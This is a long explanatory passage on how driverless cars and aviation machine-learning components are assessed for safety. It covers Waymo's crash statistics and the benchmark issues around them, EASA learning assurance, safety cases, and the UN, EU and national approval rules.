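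Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that aerospace researchers made the same kind of argument almost a quarter of a century before RAND. Ladkin also quotes the safety researcher Phil Koopman, who considers the RAND paper dated because later work has explored the limits of such calculations. One limit is that the formula assumes a constant crash rate, although the software, roads and traffic all change while the miles are being driven.

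### Waymo's record

Nearly all the public evidence on driverless crash rates concerns Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarises the early studies. Kusano and colleagues (2024) found that, over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers. Their 2025 study, which covered 56.7 million miles and split the crashes into 11 types, found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

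Waymo now publishes regular updates based on the same methods, and by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company counts crashes from the reports it must file under a standing order from NHTSA. It includes every qualifying crash in which the car was driving and hit or was hit by something, whoever was at fault. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and traffic data for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Because dense districts have more crashes, Waymo weights each district's human crash rate by how much its own cars drive there.

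The benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022 the United States had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless car that hits a human-driven one counts as one crashed vehicle in the fleet's record, so comparing the fleet with the lower rate would make it look almost twice as bad as it is.

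| Outcome, to June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from the reductions that Waymo publishes. The intervals are based on the Poisson distribution and assume that the human benchmark rate is exact, so they account for chance but not for an error in that rate. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

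The reduction varies by crash type. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes at intersections, compared with Waymo's 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures are 169 and 88. Rear-end crashes may have fallen less because the driverless car is usually the one that gets hit. In Jang's data on the more serious rear-end crashes involving any company's driverless cars, another vehicle ran into the driverless car about eight times as often as the reverse. Human drivers run into the vehicle ahead as often as they are hit from behind.

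A car that brakes abruptly could cause some of these crashes even when another vehicle hits it. Jang looked for signs of this and found that driverless cars were already stationary in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles. This is evidence against the idea that driverless cars are mostly hit because they stop where people would not, but it does not rule out abrupt braking just before impact.

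Insurance claims are another way to count crashes. Waymo worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re on a study of liability claims, in which other people seek money for damage or injury. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the results over 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with people driving recent cars with driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. All four reductions were statistically significant. The newer cars are the fairer benchmark, and using them lowered each reduction by only two percentage points.

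### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, describes its own analysis in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Companies had to report even trivial contact between a driverless car and another object, while many people never report a dented bumper. The researchers therefore read the crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They kept 22% of the 736 crashes that happened on public roads with the automation engaged.

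That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places and years. The 95% interval, which accounts only for chance, is roughly 59% to 75%. The researchers' judgement adds more uncertainty. Jang used a language model with written criteria and classed 26.8% of a similar set of crashes as definitely or possibly reportable. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its rate would still be about 60% below the human one.

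The IIHS estimate is lower than Waymo's, but it includes many minor crashes. IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, close to Waymo's 82%.

The results for individual cities agree less well. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two analyses measured different outcomes over different periods, which explains some of this gap, and the benchmarks may explain more. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times its figure for Phoenix. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may vary from place to place. If San Francisco drivers rarely report minor crashes, police records make human driving there look safer than it is. The overall result is therefore more trustworthy than any ranking of cities.

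### Roads, reporting and empty cars

Critics object that Waymo chooses easy roads. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that its cars keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that the IIHS study included no driverless freeway miles, although freeways account for 22% of the crashes human drivers report to the police. Removing freeways from the benchmark makes the comparison fair for city streets but provides no evidence about freeways. Weighting by district deals with much of the remaining problem but does not adjust for the time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do an unusually large share of their driving then, the omission makes Waymo look worse than it should.

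Waymo's injury crash rate is well below the human benchmark even without the correction for unreported human crashes. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes never reach police records, and raises the benchmark accordingly, from about 2.56 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 82% below the corrected benchmark and 74% below the uncorrected one. The benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments are not corrected, so they probably understate the human rate.

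Dependence on company data is a more serious weakness. NHTSA can act against a company that fails to report a crash, but Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, and IIHS had to rely on that mileage too. The companies also write the crash descriptions. Jang found 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the ADS had struck the other vehicle. A language model given only the written accounts identified 7 of them. In another 512 crashes, the company had named a police agency elsewhere in its report, but 237 of the written accounts did not mention the police, and the model classed those 237 crashes as not reportable.

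Waymo's injury and airbag counts rely mainly on separate fields in the report, so slanted descriptions affect them less. Liability claims are a useful check because the other party has a reason to file one whatever the company writes. A regulator could also require every operator to submit mileage. IIHS wants a standard national system for reporting crashes and mileage, partly because researchers cannot keep reading every report by hand as fleets grow.

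Injury rates are also hard to compare because robotaxis often drive empty. A crash with nobody in the car has fewer people to injure, so robotaxis can have a lower injury rate without driving any better. In Jang's data, 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. Somebody was hurt in 28% of the more serious crashes involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap with human drivers.

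Jang, however, compared how often a crash caused an injury, not how often cars crashed. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that deploy airbags have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply because empty seats may inflate the injury result but cannot explain the drop in airbag deployments.

### Too few deaths to count

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low. RAND's arithmetic supports that decision. At the 2013 national rate, 271.3 million miles of human driving would have led to about three deaths, so even a fleet with no deaths over that distance would have fallen just short of the 95% threshold. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, so it is not the right benchmark for city streets.

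The best substitute is the number of crashes that cause serious injury or death. Waymo had 3, against an expected 58. Serious and fatal crashes share many causes, such as speed and alcohol, so a large fall in one makes a fall in the other likely. The inference is weaker for faults that human drivers do not have. If an ADS very occasionally failed to see a lorry across its path, most of those crashes might be fatal, yet the crash record could fail to show the fault for hundreds of millions of miles. Scenario tests are a better way to look for such a fault.

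### A new city, a new release, another company

A good record in one city is encouraging when a company moves to another, but the company starts with no evidence from the new city. If its fleet has no injury crashes in the first million miles there, the upper limit on its crash rate is about 3 per million miles. That would be enough to show an improvement over Waymo's human benchmark in Atlanta (6.44) but not in Los Angeles (2.49).

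Early results can also mislead. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than human drivers', on a small sample. With 21 million miles there by June 2026, Waymo reported 84% fewer injury crashes. Insurers handle such cases with credibility weighting, relying mainly on the record from elsewhere at first and giving the local record more weight as it grows. This works only if the places are reasonably alike, and Waymo says none of the cities in its data has much snow.

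New software raises the same problem more often. Waymo's totals combine every release since the service began. The company argues, correctly, that recent miles dominate because the fleet has grown so much, and that splitting the data would make the results less certain. But the combined rate is still an average over many versions and may not describe the newest one.

Suppose a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. Over 5 million miles, the expected number of crashes would rise from about 3 to about 7, and a statistical test at the usual 95% confidence level would detect the change only about a third of the time. Over 16 million miles, the test would detect it about 85% of the time. Waymo's fleet drove roughly 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, so it could cover 16 million in about a month. A month of driving would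 reveal almost nothing about serious-injury crashes, because the fleet has had only three in its history. A company can also collect these miles only by putting the new release on the road, so they cannot be evidence for approving it. Waymo uses separate tests to decide whether a release is ready and treats its crash record as a check on its earlier decisions.

Waymo's crash record also can't be used to judge its competitors. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, with human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco. Waymo had driven about a million driverless miles in its pilot and crashed less often than the human drivers. Cruise had driven about three-quarters of a million and crashed significantly more often than they did. IIHS could not repeat the comparison for other companies, because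 only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

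## Checking the learned model inside a vehicle or aircraft

Scenario tests and crash counts assess only the finished automated driving system (ADS), and both can miss a fault that appears only in rare conditions. Approvers therefore also want evidence of how a company built and checked the learned models inside the system. Aviation regulators have the most developed method for this, but so far they have accepted it only for less critical functions.

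### Why tracing the code does not work

Makers of aircraft software follow a standard called DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. Engineers write down what the software must do, break this into detailed requirements, and link each piece of code to the requirement it fulfils. For example, if a warning must sound when an aircraft descends below 500 feet with its wheels up, a reviewer can find the lines of code that check the altitude and wheel position. Testers then measure how much of the code their tests have run. If no test runs a line, a requirement or a test is missing, or the line should not be there.

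The code of a neural network, the usual learned model for recognising objects in images, mostly multiplies and adds. What the network recognises depends on its weights, often millions of numbers set during training. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that people cannot interpret these weights, so engineers cannot link them to requirements. Code coverage doesn't help either, because every input uses the whole network to some degree. A single test can therefore reach 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing about how the network will handle the next image.

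Engineers can still use the older standards to show that the code multiplies and adds correctly, but a correctly coded network with badly trained weights may fail to detect a runway.

### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a substitute called learning assurance. In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA defines this as planned, systematic work to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished model must meet its requirements, perform well on data not used in its development, and tolerate disturbed inputs.

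The developer first defines an operational design domain for the model. This is more detailed than the aircraft's and may include image brightness or blur from a vibrating camera. The developer then sets requirements for the data, such as its source, the accuracy of its labels and how fully it covers the domain. To check coverage, engineers can divide each parameter's range into bands and count the examples in every combination of bands. Six parameters with five bands each give 15,625 combinations, many of which will be hard to find examples for. EASA expects performance results for every pair of parameters, which in this case means 375 combinations.

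Engineers divide the data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's weights, the "validation" set (a narrower use of the word than elsewhere in this field) to compare candidate models, and the test set for the final check. In safety-related uses, the test set must not share any data with the other two. If the test exposes a weakness and the engineers correct it, they may need a new test set, because they have adjusted the model to suit the old one.

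The developer documents the training so that others can reproduce it, then freezes the model. EASA does not currently accept models that keep learning in use.

EASA also wants a generalisation bound, a numerical limit on how much worse the model could do on new data than it did in development. One formula from statistical learning theory is

gap < √[(d × ln(2N ÷ d) + ln(1 ÷ δ)) ÷ N]

Here N is the number of training examples, d measures how complex a pattern this type of model can learn, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With a million examples, a δ of 5% and a simple model with d = 100, the error rate on new data is at most about 3 percentage points higher than in training. If d is a million, as it might be for a neural network, the bound is 83 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful. Reducing it to one point would take about 124 billion examples. EASA acknowledges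 that such bounds are often too loose for large networks without an unreasonable amount of data.

Engineers can instead calculate a bound from the test set:

gap < √[ln(1 ÷ δ) ÷ 2N]

N is now the number of test examples. With N = 10,000, the true error rate is, with 95% confidence, at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured rate, however complex the model is. This holds only if the test examples are independent and resemble the inputs the model will receive in service.

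The developer also checks how the model responds to small disturbances such as sensor noise, to fog and snow, to inputs from outside its domain, and to inputs designed to fool it.

Engineers have to convert a trained model to run on a small onboard computer, often with less precise numbers, which changes the model slightly. Suppose a detector reports an object when its score exceeds 0.5. Rounding could turn a score of 0.501 into 0.499, and the detector would no longer report the object. Engineers therefore repeat the tests on the converted model and explain any differences.

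In operation, the system must detect inputs from outside the model's domain and record data for safety monitoring and accident investigation. If the developer cannot fully verify or explain the model, EASA expects the design to deal with the remaining risk in another way. For example, a conventional program could reject implausible outputs.

### A pedestrian detector at night

The same steps work for a car. Suppose a driverless shuttle travels at up to 50 km/h and uses a learned model to detect pedestrians in its camera images. If the shuttle takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs up to 23 metres to stop. Its engineers therefore count a pedestrian as missed if the detector has not reported them by the time the shuttle is 25 metres away. They set a limit of one miss per 1,000 pedestrians and want 95% confidence that the detector meets it in each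 of four light conditions.

Their data requirement is 10,000 test pedestrians in each condition, recorded with the shuttle's own type of camera. The recordings must include children, wheelchair users and people in dark clothes. Two people check every label, and no street may appear in both the training set and the test set. The invented results are:

| Light | Misses in 10,000 | Measured miss rate | 95% upper limit | Within 0.1%? |
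|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 2 | 0.02% | 0.06% | Yes |
| Twilight | 4 | 0.04% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Night, lit street | 8 | 0.08% | 0.14% | Not shown |
| Night, unlit road | 60 | 0.60% | 0.74% | No |

On lit streets at night, the measured rate is below the limit, but the engineers have too little data to be confident about the true rate. If the true rate is 0.08%, they would need about 54,000 pedestrians for even a 50% chance of showing that it is under 0.1%.

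They could reduce the speed instead. At 30 km/h the shuttle stops in 10 metres, so the detector can report a pedestrian as late as 12 metres away. Suppose that by then it has still missed one of the 10,000 pedestrians on lit streets and 30 on unlit roads. The upper limit for lit streets falls to 0.05%, which is good enough, but unlit roads still fail. The engineers therefore allow 50 km/h in daylight and twilight and 30 km/h on lit streets at night, and exclude unlit roads at night. Because they chose the lower speed after seeing the results, they should confirm it with fresh recordings. EASA's guidance likewise lets a developer narrow a model's domain to the conditions in which it performs well enough.

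An overall average would have hidden the problem. Suppose 80% of the pedestrians the shuttle meets are in daylight, 10% in twilight, 8% on lit streets at night and 2% on unlit roads. The average miss rate is then 0.04%. A test set of 10,000 pedestrians in these proportions would include only 200 on unlit roads. The detector would miss about one of them, and it would pass about two times in three. Test data can therefore match ordinary traffic and still contain too few dangerous cases.

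To comply with the restriction, the shuttle also has to measure the light itself and slow down or stop when there is too little, because a map of street lamps will not show when one has failed.

### Aviation's rules in 2026

Aviation regulators grade software by the harm its failure could do. Level A covers catastrophic failures, and levels B, C and D cover progressively less severe ones. EASA's 2024 guidance excludes learned models from levels A and B, and limits models that learn from unlabelled data to level D. It also assumes that a person either makes the decisions or fully oversees the system.

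The perception software of a driverless car would fall outside both of these limits, because its failure can kill people and nobody aboard supervises it. Learning assurance is still a useful method for cars, but nobody in aviation has yet shown that it is enough for functions like these.

EASA is turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It planned a second for 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). In June 2026 it released a draft third issue of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation, including operations with no human user present.

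Developers still have to work out how to meet many of the objectives. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, point out that EASA does not name the tools or processes to use. A joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, should fill part of this gap. It is known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect the first edition to cover only levels C and D.

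They also report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) objects to the draft's emphasis on how developers build a model rather than on how the deployed model performs. The FAA wants evidence about the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input, and how completely the data covers the valid inputs. The agency has been working case by case and has agreed on a method for approving a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. The network recommends cruising altitudes, and the pilot decides whether to follow them, so it is at level D.

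Checking a learned model requires both reviewing how it was developed and testing the model itself. If the labellers consistently overlooked wheelchair users, the test set would contain the same error as the training set, and only a review of the labelling would reveal it. But a well-run development process can still produce a poor model, which only testing will reveal.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for cars

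Carmakers have their own standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken connection to the shuttle's camera or a software error. ISO 21448 covers systems that are dangerous even though nothing has broken, as when the detector cannot make out a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road. Developers have to look for the conditions that trigger such failures and reduce the risk.

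Neither standard gives detailed guidance on training data, although data can cause either kind of problem. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts and extends both standards for AI. It covers how to derive safety requirements for a learned model, specify and check its data sets, analyse the causes of its errors, argue that it is safe enough, and monitor it in use. Much of this resembles EASA's learning assurance.

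ISO/PAS 8800 does not set an acceptable miss rate. Two companies could follow it and still choose different limits for their pedestrian detectors, so an approver has to examine the chosen limit as well as the process.

### End-to-end systems at the UN vehicle forum

Testers can count the pedestrians a detector misses because it reports the ones it finds. An end-to-end system may output a driving decision without reporting any pedestrians. In October 2026, Japan asked the UN working group on automated driving to consider whether such systems need separate requirements.

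GlobalAutoRegs summarises Japan's concerns as limited insight into the systems' decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty finding the cause of an accident. Japan also sees advantages, including flexible responses to traffic and lower costs, because these systems depend less on detailed maps. It wants the group to agree on the issues, then decide whether they warrant special requirements, before drafting amendments.

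Developers can partly address each concern. They can train the system to report the objects it detects alongside its driving decisions, though it may report a pedestrian and still not use that information when it steers. A frozen model should also respond consistently to similar inputs, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note. On the road, however, a slight difference in timing can lead to a different manoeuvre, after which the system faces a different scene. After a crash, investigators can replay the camera images with one detail changed, such as a pedestrian's umbrella, and see whether the car would have braked. This can show which detail mattered, but not why the model learned to respond that way.

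Special rules could require every maker to provide such reports and store the images that investigators need. But regulators would have to define "end-to-end", and many systems with separate components also rely on large learned models that are just as hard to interpret. A rule for one design could also soon be out of date or discourage a system that drives better than its rivals.

Later that month, the Netherlands presented a different approach to the forum's AI group. Each company would have an AI management system, a set of documented processes for handling data, developing and testing models, controlling changes and monitoring performance. Companies would use it alongside their existing management systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. The aim is to avoid both special product tests for AI and a new approval each time a company updates its model. The general driving tests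 for an ADS would presumably remain.

This approach works for any design, so nobody has to define "end-to-end". It also suits companies that retrain their models often, since authorities would struggle to approve every version. Auditors can find problems that a vehicle test would rarely reveal, such as test images that also appear in the training data.

The FAA's objection to the aviation standard applies here too. Suppose a retrained version of the shuttle's detector misses three times as many pedestrians at twilight as the old one. If the company's process checks only the average miss rate, its staff could follow every step and still release the new version, and an auditor might find nothing wrong with the records. Without a new approval, that version might reach the road before anyone outside the company tested it.

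The management system therefore looks like a valuable addition to testing the model but a poor substitute for it. An authority could keep a private set of recorded scenes and run every new release on them. It would require a new approval only if the results got worse or the company wanted to widen the operational design domain. This would cost much less than approving every update from scratch.

Neither proposal is close to becoming a rule. The AI group is still drafting a reference document on managing AI risks, and GlobalAutoRegs lists human oversight among the open questions for the group's meeting on 14 December.

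### Vehicles and aircraft under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. The Act's requirements apply directly to many of these products, such as medical devices and lifts, but most of the Act does not apply directly to vehicles and aircraft, which are on a separate list. Instead, the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules on AI under the existing vehicle and aviation laws. These requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

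This means a carmaker does not have to get the same pedestrian detector approved under two separate systems. It also lets specialists adapt requirements that do not fit. Human oversight, for example, must mean something different in a car with nobody aboard than in an office where an employee reviews each decision. But an instruction to take requirements into account leaves the Commission a lot of discretion, and the 2024 Act set no deadline for new vehicle or aviation rules.

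The aviation regulator, EASA, has acted first, with a 2025 proposal that it presents as a response to the Act's high-risk requirements. The Commission will have to consider those requirements for automated cars when it next revises its technical rules for approving an ADS.

Amendments to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, they delay the high-risk obligations for regulated products by 12 months, to August 2028. The delay has little direct effect on car and aircraft makers, because most of those obligations never applied to them directly. The amendments also make a technical correction to the civil aviation regulation. Machinery is affected more, because it now gets much the same indirect treatment as vehicles and aircraft. The Commission must write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules, and these should apply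 by 2 August 2028.

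## Making the safety case and granting approval

By this stage a company has simulator results, track tests, road miles and records of how it trained its models. It combines them in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. New UN rules for automated driving systems (ADS) make this document central to the approval decision.

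### A safety case for fifty taxis

Suppose a company wants to run 50 driverless taxis in the middle of one city. Its main claim is that software version 4.2 is free from unreasonable risk when the taxis carry passengers on lit streets in the central district, at up to 50 km/h, in dry weather or rain. This wording lets the assessor see what the case does not cover, such as snow, the suburbs and version 4.3.

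The argument is that the company has found the ways in which a taxi could hurt someone and has reduced the risk from each to an acceptable level. HORIBA MIRA (2023), an engineering consultancy, started in a similar way with the hazards of road transport in general, including collisions and direct harm to passengers, and set a safety goal for each. The taxi company makes a separate claim for each hazard. Four of them, with invented evidence, might be:

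| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi detects people in its path | In tests, the cameras and the lidar each miss 1 person in 1,000 | The two sensors miss people independently |
| It stops safely when a part fails | 500 staged faults, each followed by a safe stop | The staged faults include every serious kind |
| It stays within its permitted area | 60,000 km with a supervisor aboard and no departures | The map is up to date |
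| Passengers can get out safely | Trials with 120 people, including wheelchair users | There is room to stop at the kerb |

Each row also needs an argument that connects the evidence to the claim. The taxi brakes if either the cameras or the lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) detects a person, so it fails to brake only when both miss the same person. The company estimates the chance of this at 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. If 1,000 people a day step in front of the company's taxis, both would miss the same person about once every three years.

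For the second claim, the company has to specify which parts must be working. HORIBA MIRA calls this a minimum equipment list, and a system can have several. For example, the taxi might continue at 30 km/h with one side camera broken, but it would have to stop if its backup brakes had a fault.

The company can also use the assumptions to decide what to watch after launch. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs*, written for a British scheme, has manufacturers specify in the safety case any extra monitoring needed to check that its arguments still hold. The taxi company might compare its map with the city's list of roadworks every morning.

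### How an assessor attacks it

A good assessor tries to prove the case wrong. The assumption about the sensors is a promising place to start, because heavy rain affects both cameras and lidar. Suppose that 1% of encounters happen in heavy rain, when each sensor misses 5% of people, and that each misses only 0.05% the rest of the time. The average is still about 1 in 1,000, exactly as the company reported. But the chance that both miss the same person is

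0.01 × 0.05² + 0.99 × 0.0005² ≈ 0.000025

or about 1 in 40,000. That is 25 times the company's figure, and it means that a taxi fails to detect somebody about every 40 days. Every test result in the table can be correct and the conclusion still badly wrong. The company could fix this by excluding heavy rain or adding a sensor that copes with it.

Missing hazards are harder to find because there is nothing on the page to check. The table has no row for a passenger who opens a door into a cyclist's path, or for a taxi that blocks a fire engine. It also leaves out what the taxi does after a crash. Pulling over to the kerb is a sensible response to most faults, but it could be deadly if somebody is under the car. An assessor can look for these gaps by comparing the company's list with incident reports from other fleets and asking firefighters, cyclists and disabled passengers what worries them.

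The assessor should also ask which software version produced each result. Perhaps version 4.1 drove 52,000 of the 60,000 kilometres, and the company says the later update changed only how the taxi chooses a pick-up spot. If that function is a separate program, engineers may be able to show that the rest is unchanged. If they retrained a model that the whole system uses, the old kilometres are much weaker evidence, and the company should at least run both versions through the same scenarios and explain every difference.

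Circular claims can look convincing because all the numbers agree. To measure how often the cameras miss people, the company needs a list of the people who were there. If it made that list with its own detection software, anyone the software missed is also missing from the list, and the measured miss rate will be close to zero. To check for this, the assessor can have people label a sample of the recordings, or compare the recordings with data from a separate roadside sensor.

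Similar circular reasoning can occur company-wide. Managers may argue that the safety case is sound because an audited process produced it, and then cite the safety case as proof that the process works. Only evidence from outside the process, such as a test the company did not choose, can avoid this circularity.

### From audit to approval under the UN rules

The UN's Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 set out nearly the same technical requirements. Regulation No. 185 belongs to the 1958 treaty on type approval and covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for national rules under a separate 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, China and Canada.

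An applicant must first show that it has a safety management system, which is a set of documented processes for finding, controlling and following up safety risks. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), these processes must cover development, production and use on the road, with periodic independent audits, both internal and external. Under draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the authority checks that the safety policy covers matters such as the company's structure, the risks of its work and how it involves its staff. An auditor could test the system by tracing an old fault report from the first complaint to the repair.

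Audits can easily be reduced to checking that documents exist. In July 2026 the guidance drafters considered removing an expectation that companies develop their staff's competence through structured training. The replacement text covers whether the company has training plans and maintains them.

The applicant then presents its test evidence from simulation, tracks and real roads. It must show that its simulator is credible and explain the simulator's limits, and the authority judges whether each test environment suited its purpose. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American trade group for carmakers and their suppliers, complains that the rules on simulators cover even the qualifications of individual staff.

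The safety case must then show that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The authority examines it much as the taxi assessor did. The vehicle must also have a data recorder for automated driving so that investigators can find out what the system did.

The authority can ask for demonstrations, further audits or more tests to confirm the company's claims. These tests cannot establish a low failure rate. If a taxi stops for a dummy in 20 runs out of 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. The tests are more useful for checking the company's predictions. If the safety case predicts that the taxi will stop 3 metres short on a wet road and it stops 1 metre short, the assessor has reason to doubt the simulator that produced hundreds of other results.

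Under Regulation No. 185, the authority grants or refuses type approval, and other countries that apply the regulation recognise its decision. This saves a manufacturer from repeating the process in each country, but a mistaken approval also carries over to those countries. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements also apply to authorities that receive an approval from abroad. Britain answered that they apply only to the authority that grants it (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The receiving country may therefore have nobody able to spot a weak safety case.

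Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for national law and does not itself lead to an approval. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a designated assessor may review the safety case, depending on how each country puts the regulation into law.

### Why there are so few pass marks

Japan, which co-chaired the drafting group, told the UN vehicle forum in March 2026 that the two regulations rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. One good reason is that vehicles and roads vary so much. A test of motorway merging is useless for a shuttle that never leaves a town centre, and a list of tests for every vehicle and every road would be unmanageably long. Companies also know published tests in advance and can train a model to do well on them. In a safety case, the company has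 to explain why its tests suit the roads where its vehicles will drive, which is harder to fake by rehearsing a few manoeuvres.

The drawback is that nobody can say beforehand how much evidence is enough. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warns of a duty to test with no defined end point. It also objects to a requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", since no car can rule out a blocked sensor or a person who steps out too late for it to avoid them. It would rather use the standard of unreasonable risk throughout. That seems right for a safety case, because no finite set of tests could support a claim of zero collisions.

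Like the carmakers, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) wants objective criteria for deciding whether an ADS matches a competent and careful driver. In its December 2024 survey of 2,130 American adults, 59% strongly supported and 20% somewhat supported a "vision test" to check that automated vehicles detect people, vehicles and objects as well as a human driver would.

A short set of common tests would also be useful. For instance, authorities could require the taxi to stop for a child-sized dummy at dusk, whatever the claims in its safety case. Passing would prove little about the rest of its driving, but authorities could quickly refuse approval if it failed. Each authority would also have at least one result to compare with the others'.

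### The gaps Britain found

In a paper dated 30 September 2026, Britain compared the requirements in Regulation No. 185 with what authorities must assess under it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, some requirements have no specific assessment provision, some assessment provisions correspond to no requirement, and in other places the wording differs too much for the two to match directly.

If a requirement has no matching assessment provision, one authority may examine it closely while another accepts the applicant's word. An applicant could also fail on an assessment provision that has no matching requirement. Britain asked whether to keep the assessment section as it is, align it with the requirements, simplify it, merge it into other sections or delete it. Deleting it would remove its contradictions with the requirements, but also much of what keeps authorities consistent.

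A second British paper, revised in October, lists more specific faults. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the text does not define "area of operation", has no provisions on reactivating the system after a fault clears, and leaves it unclear how authorities should assess the information that makers give to users. The missing definition matters because the system has to obey the traffic rules of its area of operation, and the taxi company and the authority could disagree about whether that means the streets it serves or the whole country.

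The group that will amend the regulations is due to hold its first meeting on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. Many of the first applicants will probably have to work with the current text. Separate workshops on putting the rules into practice began in October, and their guidance could settle some disputes sooner.

### Adopted by the forum, but not yet in force

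The UN vehicle forum voted for both documents in June 2026. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, although some reports say it is. The error may come partly from articles such as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, which predicted that the rules would take effect about a month after the vote.

The United Nations formally notified the treaty's members of the regulation in a depositary notice dated 30 July 2026. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months of the notice, and it enters into force on the day of its adoption. That period ends on 30 January 2027, though a November status report on GlobalAutoRegs gives 28 January as the possible date. No authority can grant an approval under the regulation before it enters into force. It does not bind a member that has objected or has given notice that it does not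 intend to apply the regulation from that date.

A Global Technical Regulation, by contrast, has no force in any country until that country writes it into national law, even though a favourable vote establishes the regulation at once (NHTSA, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). Members are expected to start the process of adopting it, and any member that decides against doing so must give the forum its reasons in writing.

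### Four national routes

The same taxi would face quite different procedures in the EU, Britain, China and the United States.

| | What the system has to pass | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Type approval under Regulation 2022/1426 | Now, mostly in small series |
| Britain | Type approval, then authorisation | Full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
| China | Mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 | New types from July 2027, all types from July 2028 |
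| United States | The maker's own certification to standards with no driving test | Now |

The EU already combines tests with a review of the manufacturer's safety argument. The European Commission reasoned that automated driving was too complex for performance tests alone, so manufacturers must also document that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The assessment rules first cover how to choose traffic scenarios, then the safety concept and an audit of the safety management system. The 2026 amendment began to lift the small-series limit only for valet parking, so the limit still applies to robotaxis. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring Regulation No. 185 into its own system soon after adoption.

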